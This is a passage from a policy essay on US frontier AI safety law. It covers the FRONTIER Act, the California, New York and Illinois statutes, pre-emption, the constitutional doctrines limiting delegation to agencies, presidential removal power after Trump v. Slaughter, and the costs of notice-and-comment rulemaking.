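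Penalties belong in the statute because they are the most coercive part of the law and developers deserve fair warning of them. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the reporting, framework and assessment duties, and each day counts as a separate violation. A breach that lasted a year could lead to fines of $365 million. That would be more than a fifth of annual revenue for a developer at the top tier's revenue floor of about $1.7 billion, but only 0.6% for a company with revenue of $60 billion. A maximum set as a share of revenue would avoid this disparity.

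### What three states have already fixed

State legislatures made many of these choices first. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act and places heavier duties on developers earning more than $500 million a year. It defines catastrophic harm in almost the same terms and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Developers set the risk thresholds, tests and safeguards in their own published frameworks, which they must follow. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

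New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on frameworks that developers write. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and its maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The main difference is that New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, with power to write regulations, so some updates won't need a new statute.

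Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed shortly before the June federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office describes the Illinois bill as closely related to the other two.

All three laws leave it to the developer to decide whether its safety practices are adequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that no existing law or proposal at the time required those practices to address the risks adequately. The lack of such a requirement may be why the three laws passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

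### Developers' frameworks or government standards

The main dispute of 2026 was whether federal law should keep this arrangement, in which developers write and publish their own safety standards and are held accountable for following them. Its supporters have a reasonable case. A developer's engineers know its models best and can replace an outdated test in a week. Publication lets researchers and customers compare companies, and audits make it harder for companies to break their promises.

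An audit's weakness is that it checks a company against its own promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could weaken its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons. Breaking a promise could cost it $1 million a day, which would give its lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises that are hard to break. The Under Secretary could prevent this by issuing specific minimum requirements on time. ARI alleges that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

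Disclosure also depends on insiders who are willing to speak up. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique posted on an online forum, is more precise. It says an employee could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel but would have no protection against being fired for doing so. The June draft included such protection.

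ARI wants any federal law to meet six conditions. Developers must not set the standards alone, and the government must have the final authority to set and enforce them. Models must pass substantive tests before release. There must be a clear procedure for restricting dangerous models. Independent assessors must check compliance, and the government must do this at first because no private market for it exists yet. Federal law may displace state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

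A coalition of twenty organisations and five individuals made similar demands in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, which ARI (2026) published. They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The signatories included Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. The two camps overlap, however. The consumer group Public Knowledge signed the letter and also praised the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

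Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, backed government standards in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles covering catastrophic risks and other AI harms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would set standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. This was a considerable shift for Cantwell, who had earlier co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. The framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement for later negotiation.

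*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish the scale within six months. The scale would be modelled on the categories the government already uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks.

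These plans would take the standard away from companies and give it mostly to agencies rather than Congress. A hazard scale would leave officials to decide which safeguards each level of danger requires. The FRONTIER Act at least answers that question in statute, though loosely. Agency standards would also face the delays of ordinary rulemaking, and neither the coalition letter nor Cantwell's framework explains how to avoid them. A statute could combine the two approaches by stating the acceptable level of risk and the duty to meet it, while an agency sets and revises the tests.

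### When Congress overrides the states

Mistakes in a federal statute matter more if the statute pre-empts (overrides) state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must pre-empt state law because differing state rules are costly and confusing. California and New York do set different reporting deadlines, though a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one.

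The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping pre-emption. The July bill would pre-empt state law on fewer subjects and without a time limit. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal Act.

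The pre-emption clause protects developers of any AI model, but the federal duties that replace state law apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer trained the dangerous hacking model with 5 × 10^25 operations, no federal rule under the Act would require a report on it, and no state could require one through a law aimed at AI developers.

The clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply from enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. This could create another gap, because California might have to stop enforcing its framework requirement months before the federal one began. A court might read the word "new" as exempting laws already in force, but Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

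Three states have passed frontier safety laws, while Congress is still considering its first. New York and Illinois could build on California's law. Under the July bill, those legislatures could not fix an outdated federal rule on these subjects and would have to wait for Congress to do so. If pre-emption began only once the federal rules were in force, and expired unless Congress renewed it, companies could have a single national standard without states being barred from legislating indefinitely.

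## How much discretion may Congress give an agency?

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials and licensed evaluators would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, guided by one sentence of the statute. A developer that lost money because of such a judgement could argue that the US Constitution requires Congress to make that judgement itself, or that Congress never gave the agency the power to make it. Courts would use three doctrines to assess these arguments.

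| Doctrine | What a court asks | What falls if the government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nondelegation | Did Congress give the agency an intelligible principle to follow? | The part of the statute that grants the power |
| Major questions | Did Congress clearly authorise a decision of this significance? | The agency's action, while the statute survives |
| *Loper Bright* | Is the agency's reading of the statute the best one, or did Congress leave the choice to the agency? | The agency's reading and whatever rests on it |

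Challengers last won a nondelegation case against a federal agency's powers in the Supreme Court in 1935, but they have won much more recently under the other two doctrines.

### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress cannot pass that power to anyone else. But in *J. W. Hampton v. United States*, a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that Congress may leave choices to the executive if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that courts look for a general policy that the agency must pursue and for limits on its authority.

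Most statutes pass the test easily. The Court has upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices and, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. FDLI notes that 1935 was the only year in which the Court used the test to invalidate a statute.

Both 1935 cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Act let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, but gave him no guidance on when to do it. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the Act let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, often after trade associations had drafted them. The Court held that "fair competition" was too open-ended to limit the president, who could in effect write law for the entire economy. An AI statute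 would resemble these provisions if it let an official ban any model for any reason, or approve whatever safety code the industry proposed.

Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A law requiring sex offenders to register had left the attorney general to decide how it applied to people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the five, warned that if this delegation was unconstitutional, so was most of government. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He would have allowed Congress to do only three things:

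- decide the policy itself and let the executive fill in details
- make a rule's application depend on facts that the executive finds
- assign the executive tasks that are not legislative in the first place, such as some in foreign affairs.

Gorsuch's test would probably allow a version of the hacking rule in which Congress bans the release of any model able to take over a hospital's network without human help, and an agency finds out which models can. It would probably forbid a version that bans "unreasonably dangerous" models, because the agency would have to decide how much danger is unreasonable, and Gorsuch would leave that policy choice to Congress.

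### The Court keeps the old test

Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law in *Gundy* but said he would support rethinking the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who did not take part in the case, later showed some interest in Gorsuch's view. Five votes for a stricter test therefore seemed possible when the Court heard its next major case on the issue, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

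Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payments, and the statute does not cap them. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld the scheme six to three because Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the FCC, according to SCOTUSblog.

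Kagan, writing for the majority, read the statute's call for "sufficient" support as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC must raise enough money for the programme and no more. She declined to require a numerical limit in laws that raise revenue, partly because such a requirement would threaten many other statutes. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented, arguing that the payments were taxes, that taxing is Congress's job, and that "sufficient" limits very little when the agency also helps decide how much service people should get. Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch in *Gundy*, sided with Kagan.

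The FCC won, but Kagan read the statute as giving the commission quite limited authority, as *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* points out. The paper comes from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limits on agencies. A court can save a broad grant of power by reading it narrowly, so an agency may win the constitutional argument and still have less room to act.

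The decision also left room for future challenges. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, identifies several guardrails in it. Courts ask whether they and the public can tell if an agency has followed the law, and they read a vague phrase in the context of the whole statute. The main opinions also stressed that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. The Cato Institute argues that the Court's precedents do not rule out striking down a statute in a later case.

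Kavanaugh suggested in a concurring opinion that the Court might not need a stricter test, because its decisions on major questions and on deference to agencies had already eased many of the worries about broad delegation.

### Major questions and the end of deference

The major questions doctrine concerns what Congress has authorised rather than what it could authorise. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had read a Clean Air Act provision on the "best system of emission reduction" as allowing a plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The Court said that an agency claiming such extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and found none.

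Kagan's dissent in that case applies well to a fast-moving technology. She argued that Congress often uses broad language on purpose, because it knows that unforeseeable problems will arise. A court that insists on specific authority for each big new problem defeats that purpose. The majority replied that without such a requirement, an agency can find enormous powers in an old phrase that no legislator understood to grant them.

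In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. This suggests that an official who invokes a real danger from AI will still need a statute whose text grants the power to act.

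*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) applies to smaller questions, which come up more often. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended that, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the best reading may be that Congress left a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons for its choice.

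### Testing "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

The FRONTIER Act's defenders would have a strong case under the intelligible-principle test. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives far more guidance than a standard like "the public interest". It states a policy that benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk, defines catastrophic risk in detail, and applies the standard only to assessments of a handful of very large developers.

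They could also cite *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), in which the Court upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The Court said Congress need not specify how much of a harm is too much.

A challenger would answer that the Act tells officials to compare two quantities without saying how to measure either. In the earlier invented example, a model was worth $20 billion a year and might enable a $100 billion attack. Three officials could judge it like this:

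| Official | Benefit counted | Yearly chance of attack | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 10% | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| B | $20 billion | 30% | $30 billion | Unacceptable |
| C | $5 billion, because users could get the rest from rival models | 10% | $10 billion | Unacceptable |

All three have applied the statute. A and B disagree about a fact that nobody can measure well, while A and C disagree about what "anticipated benefits" means. The challenger would argue that if a court could not say that any of them had broken the law, the standard does not constrain them. The objection is stronger under Gorsuch's test in *Gundy*, because trading lives against economic gains is the sort of policy choice he would reserve for Congress.

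The standard would probably survive. Six justices accepted vaguer language in *Consumers' Research*. Courts also require less guidance when Congress delegates less power, and under the current Act little follows from failing the standard. The Under Secretary uses it to license evaluators, and the evaluators use it to write reports. The emergency orders that can stop a model depend on a different finding, that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Secretary of Commerce need not weigh the model's benefits. If Congress added a duty to hold back any model that failed the benefit test, the same standard would confer much more power, and courts could reasonably ask for more guidance.

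The major questions doctrine would cause little trouble for the emergency orders either, since the Act expressly allows the Secretary to suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. It is a greater threat to rules that an ambitious Under Secretary might add. The Act calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", in a passage about licensing evaluators. If the Under Secretary used those words to forbid the release of every model that an evaluator found inadequate, developers would probably win a court challenge. Their lawyers would argue that Congress does not hide a power over the whole industry in a list of licensing rules, and they would quote Trahan's office, which called the rulemaking authority "narrow".

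Under *Loper Bright*, the disagreement between A and C matters most because it raises the question of whether the meaning of "anticipated benefits" is a legal question for judges or a choice that Congress left to the Under Secretary. Elsewhere the Act explicitly grants discretion. The Under Secretary must set coverage thresholds at the level that the Under Secretary "determines is best calculated" to cover the dangerous models. The definition of acceptable risk has no such words, although it uses the flexible term "adequate". A judge might therefore permanently settle what counts as a benefit, and the agency could not revise the answer as it learned more.

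Congress could fix this by adding "as determined by the Under Secretary by regulation", but an open grant of discretion strengthens the nondelegation objection. It would be safer to guide that discretion in the same clause by specifying whether benefits available from other models count, whose losses matter, and which way to err when the probabilities are very uncertain. This guidance would not go out of date when new models appear.

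### Regulating AI under an old statute

An agency could instead act now under an existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make rules against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and might call it unfair to release a model without testing whether it can hack. Chief Justice Roberts described that phrase as "startlingly abstract" in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the FTC's leadership.

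Congress has since limited "unfair" to practices causing substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FRONTIER Act strikes a similar balance, so the two laws would fare about equally under the intelligible-principle test.

The major questions doctrine could prevent the FTC from using its existing consumer protection law to regulate frontier AI safety. Congress wrote that law to protect consumers from businesses, decades before anyone trained a frontier model, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would never have dealt with the model's developer. In 2024 the FTC issued a comparably ambitious rule, which banned nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. It relied on a different phrase in the same law, "unfair methods of competition". A federal court in Texas set the ban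 aside before it took effect.

Reporting requirements are less vulnerable to legal challenge than bans. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on training any model with more than 10^26 operations. He did this by executive order, which is far quicker than passing a statute, but President Trump revoked it with another order in January 2025.

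The FRONTIER Act would limit officials' use of older statutes to restrict AI models. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Courts could not read another law as permitting such a restriction unless that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. This protects developers from improvised bans, but it also makes any gap in the Act more serious. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside both the emergency power and the exclusivity clause, so an official who wanted to stop it would still have to find authority in an older statute.

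### An expert commission that the president can fire

Many people who distrust both politicians and AI companies would like an expert commission independent of both. The traditional American design, which Congress used for the FTC in 1914, has five commissioners, no more than three from one party, serving seven-year terms. The law let a president dismiss commissioners for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but not for disagreeing about policy. The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress copied the design for dozens of agencies.

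In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Writing for the majority, Roberts began with the text of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president. He reasoned that officers who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can remove them at will. The Court classed the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive.

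An AI commission that could set binding tests or hold back a model would have the same powers. Under *Slaughter*, Congress could not protect its members from removal unless the commission fell within an exception.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the obvious candidate for an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused, 5–4, to let the president remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court found that she was likely to win because the president had not given her a proper chance to respond to his allegations. It also reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential control.

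Lawyers disagree about how much *Cook* settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats it as upholding the governors' protection from removal. The constitutional scholar Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, reads it as a narrow ruling about notice. On either reading, it offers little to an AI commission, which has no equivalent from the 1790s. Supporters could argue that political interference would be as damaging in AI safety as in interest rates, but the Court based its exception on history as well as on that danger.

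Congress can no longer protect most regulators with power over companies from being fired by the president. This weakens credible commitment as a reason for delegating, because a promise to keep dangerous models off the market is harder to believe if the president can fire the people who are supposed to keep it.

### Whether presidential control is democratic

The majority saw the result as a gain for democracy. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so if the president controls every regulator, they know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts added that independence from the president often makes an agency more dependent on members of Congress, who can pressure it without taking responsibility for what it does.

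Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that accountability is one of several constitutional values, including stability and impartiality, and that elected presidents and Congresses had balanced them in this way for 140 years. She also denied that the FTC was beyond political control, since presidents choose its chair and influence its budget, and its priorities had changed from one administration to the next. In her view, the protection prevented presidents from using agencies to punish their enemies and reward their allies.

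The majority's argument is about input legitimacy, the voters' say over who governs. It works best for large, visible choices. Voters could plausibly punish a president who released a model that shut down hospitals. They are much less likely to notice that an official changed a pass mark after a call from the White House. Even if they did notice, they would have only one vote to judge that and everything else the president had done, and a second-term president will not face them again.

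Sotomayor's argument is closer to what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy, because it depends on people trusting the process. In the Navigator poll, independent experts were the most trusted choice to regulate AI, which suggests many Americans would share her concern. But her dissent is weaker on what voters can do when a protected commission makes a bad decision. If the experts set the hacking test too leniently, the president could not dismiss them merely for poor judgement about risk.

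### What Congress can still build

The ruling leaves room for independent bodies that do not exercise executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. Congress could probably protect the leaders of a testing institute from dismissal if the institute reported to Congress and published its findings. If those findings automatically bound developers, a court would be more likely to conclude that the institute exercised executive power. The institute could report on a model, but someone answerable to the president would have to decide how to respond.

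For commissions with binding powers, the Congressional Research Service suggests other checks, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party. The Service warns that these could leave an agency slow or unable to act, which is a serious drawback when tests need revising every few months. These checks also wouldn't stop the president from firing commissioners. A president who opposed regulation might fire enough of them to break the quorum and block all new rules.

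Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire, appoints the Under Secretary and has the final say on emergency orders, so the Under Secretary would not be independent of the president. *Slaughter* therefore changes little in the bill, but it removes the most familiar alternative, an independent agency. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects agency policy to swing more from one administration to the next (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). One Under Secretary might count benefits as Official A does and the next as Official C does, even if the models and the statute stayed the same.

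Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but warned that the president now controls broad lawmaking powers that Congress had given to agencies it believed were independent. A company out of favour with the White House could face coordinated pressure from several regulators. Congress will struggle to take the powers back because a president can veto the attempt. Undoing a grant that passed by a simple majority may therefore require two-thirds of each house. Gorsuch wants courts to enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly.

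He may not get the votes, but his reasoning is a good guide for anyone drafting an AI statute, since limits on an official's discretion now have to come mostly from the statute's text. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section requires the Secretary to give written reasons, notify congressional committees within three days, and renew a final order every 90 days or let it lapse. The Act places no comparable limits on how the Under Secretary weighs a model's benefits against its dangers.

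## What does notice-and-comment rulemaking add, and what does it cost?

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to use notice-and-comment rulemaking for every regulation. Outsiders could read each rule in draft, object to it and get a response before it took effect. The process delays rules, though little of the delay comes from the statute that created the procedure.

### From draft to binding rule

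Congress passed that statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, in 1946. The section on rulemaking, which appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, would fit on a page. Presidents, courts and later Congresses added most of the rest. As the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes it, an important rule now goes through these steps:

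1. Agency staff draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the draft and collects other agencies' views.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
4. Anyone may send written comments.
5. The agency considers the comments, revises the rule and writes its responses.
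6. OIRA reviews the final version.
7. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose.
8. At least 30 days pass before the rule takes effect.
9. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down.

President Clinton's 1993 *Executive Order 12866* sets the timetable for OIRA's reviews. It covers rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year and rules that raise novel policy issues, so a frontier AI rule would almost certainly qualify. OIRA has up to 90 days for a review, or 45 if it has already reviewed the material and nothing important has changed. The budget director can add 30 days, and the agency can ask for more.

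A new AI office could also struggle to meet President Trump's policy that agencies offset the cost of each new rule by removing the costs of at least ten old ones, as far as the law permits. The office would have no old rules to repeal, so the Commerce Department would have to find them elsewhere or get an exception.

The other requirement, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, is that OIRA must approve rules that make companies disclose information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a disclosure requirement that lacks this approval. An agency that skipped this step to save time might therefore be unable to enforce its rule.

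### Writing for the judge

Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The agency in that case had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering a rule that required airbags alone.

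Agencies must also answer significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court put an air pollution rule on hold, 5–4, largely because the agency had probably not adequately answered a concern about whether the rule would still make sense if some states dropped out. Officials can't predict which comment will matter to a judge, so they answer almost everything of substance. The 1946 statute requires a "concise general statement", but the explanation of a major rule can run to hundreds of pages.

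The hacking rule from earlier blocks any model that breaks into more than 40 of 100 simulated networks. A developer might object in a comment that its model broke into 45 only because the networks had no human defenders. The agency may still be right to choose 40, but saying that its experts thought the limit prudent would be a weak defense in court. A better defense would link test scores to attacks on real companies, but that evidence may not exist yet. The Congressional Research Service doubts that procedure is always the main cause of long rulemakings, and lists missing data among the other possible causes.

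A final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which means commenters could reasonably have anticipated it. If they couldn't, the agency has to propose the change and take comments again. This is awkward when tests go out of date in months. Suppose a new model beats every network in the proposed test while the agency is still reading comments. The sensible response is to switch to a harder test, but developers could argue that they had no chance to comment on it.

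An agency can protect itself by proposing several tests, a range of pass marks and a method for choosing between them. The draft then takes longer to write because each option needs its own evidence.

Courts also expect agencies to reveal the data behind a proposal. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court refused to enforce a rule on smoked fish partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the scientific studies it relied on. An AI agency might publish retired hacking tests and their results while keeping the current test secret so that developers can't train for it, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

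### A 180-day calendar

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue its main rules. If OIRA took its full 90 days to review the proposal and 45 to review the final version, and the public had the 60 days to comment that the executive order recommends, those three steps would take 195 days. Writing the rule and reading the comments would take additional time.

The hypothetical calendar below would meet the deadline.

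| Days after enactment | Step | Time allowed here | Normal allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Draft the proposal and cost estimates, showing OIRA early versions | 40 days | No limit, and often years |
| 41–60 | First OIRA review | 20 days | Up to 90 days |
| 61–63 | Publish the proposal | 3 days | No limit |
| 64–93 | Public comment, with paperwork approval under way | 30 days | 60 days |
| 94–143 | Finish analysing comments, revise the rule and write responses | 50 days | No limit, and often many months |
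| 144–170 | Second OIRA review | 27 days | Up to 45 days |
| 171–180 | Make corrections and publish the final rule | 10 days | No limit |

The Act's deadline is for issuing the rule, so the waiting period comes afterwards. The rule could take effect on day 210, or day 240 if it counts as "major". GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists the criteria, which include significant harm to competition or innovation as well as a $100 million effect. Developers would then have 125 days to adapt before their first safety frameworks were due.

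White House review takes 135 of the 195 days, so it is the obvious place to save time. In October 2025, OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* set presumptive limits of 28 days for reviewing most deregulatory actions and 14 days for reviewing repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. Those limits do not cover new safety rules, but the president could apply them to those rules without a new law.

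Halving the comment period to 30 days is harder to defend. A large developer has lawyers who can respond in a month, but a hospital association may need that long to work out what the rule means. Still, 30 days would not be unusual, since Dudley, a former head of OIRA, notes that agencies allow less than the usual 60 days for urgent matters. The Commerce Department could make up some time by starting work before the bill passed.

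The time allowed for drafting may be the least realistic part of the calendar. After President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs, the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a rule making that reporting regular. It allowed 30 days for comment, but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later. That rule would only have required companies to provide information, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have a new office write three sets of rules at once.

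Even on this schedule, the final rule comes 117 days after the proposal. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about six flagship models in that time.

### Whose comments change rules

Comments change rules, though political scientists disagree about who benefits. Marissa Golden's 1998 study, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, examined 11 rules from three agencies. Businesses dominated the comments on many of them, but Golden found no undue business influence on the results. Susan Yackee's *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006) covered 40 rules and found that agencies often moved the final version towards what interest groups requested.

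*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the two Yackees whose work on delay appears earlier, examined which commenters got the changes they requested. It covered about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

Lobbying continues during White House review of rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the Office of Management and Budget, OIRA's parent office. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups had lobbied on them, but not when only public interest groups had.

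None of these studies proves that agencies favour business unfairly. A company that has to follow a rule often knows best which part won't work, and an agency that fixes that part will appear in the data to have given in to business. Most of the rules in the 2006 studies attracted little public attention, whereas any rule from an AI safety office would attract more. Businesses would probably also disagree about a hacking rule, since the banks and hospitals that suffer attacks have different interests from the developers. Still, the findings weaken the claim that an open comment period gives everyone an equal say.

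### Does procedure earn the right to rule?

According to a review in Jotwell, the usual defence of these steps is that they make up for doubts about agencies' legitimacy, stop industries from capturing their regulators and let the public take part. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) calls this defence exaggerated and harmful. Bagley accepts that procedure can help with legitimacy and capture, but argues that it does so less directly than lawyers assume and may make both problems worse. A slow agency that fails to solve problems loses respect, and groups that can afford lawyers are best able to use a complicated process.

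Bagley begins by asking why supporters of regulation kept defending procedure when Republican legislators kept proposing more of it because they knew it would hamper agencies. Notice & Comment's *The Procedure Fetish* sets out the same puzzle. An essay from the Niskanen Center goes further and would judge the administrative state's legitimacy by how well it works. In Schmidt's terms, this puts output legitimacy, which depends on results, ahead of throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process.

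The Trump administration's recent conduct supports part of Bagley's case. When it wanted to repeal rules quickly, it shortened White House review and urged agencies to skip public comment where they could. OIRA's memo cites Pierce's article on ossification. Officials evidently think procedure slows them down. But removing it did not guarantee speed. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reports that agencies were missing their own deadlines and that courts were repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals.

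The administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw defends agencies' duty to give reasons in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy* (2018). Legislators can vote for a bill for any reason or none, because voters can remove them. Agency officials are unelected, so on Mashaw's view they need to justify their power with public reasons that others can test.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains why this can work even when the official knows far more than the judge. A court may not know whether 40 is the right pass mark, but it can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons instead of inventing better ones later. Caputo adds that people affected by a rule often know things the agency doesn't.

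Mashaw's argument convincingly supports requiring agencies to give reasons, but it does much less to justify the delay. A few pages explaining why the pass mark is 40 rather than 60 would let a security researcher find a mistake, and writing them does not require a 90-day White House review. There is also little reason to think that a 600-page preamble makes the public trust a rule more, since few people will ever hear of it.

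White House review serves a democratic purpose by giving an elected president control over what agencies do, which was also the majority's concern in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But a president can exercise this control in 28 days, and the executive order already requires agencies to identify the changes OIRA requested.

Procedure also protects existing rules. After *Slaughter*, a new president could replace the officials of most AI regulators on the first day in office, but repealing their rules would generally require another rulemaking, with evidence and reasons. Bagley is right that procedure favours the status quo. Frontier AI currently has no binding federal safety standard, but once an agency issued one, the same procedure would help keep it in place.

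*Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, a reply to Bagley, points reformers to the text of the 1946 statute, which requires far less procedure than agencies now follow. Congress could return to something similar in an AI statute by setting a 30-day comment period, limiting White House review to 28 days, and telling courts to overlook errors that probably made no difference to the rule.

### Fake comments and automated officials

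In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by large broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who supported net neutrality had generated another 7.7 million with simple software.

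The fake comments probably had little effect on the outcome, because agencies don't decide rules by counting comments. An agency has to answer a good argument only once, whether it arrives in one letter or a million. Duplicates are also easy to spot.

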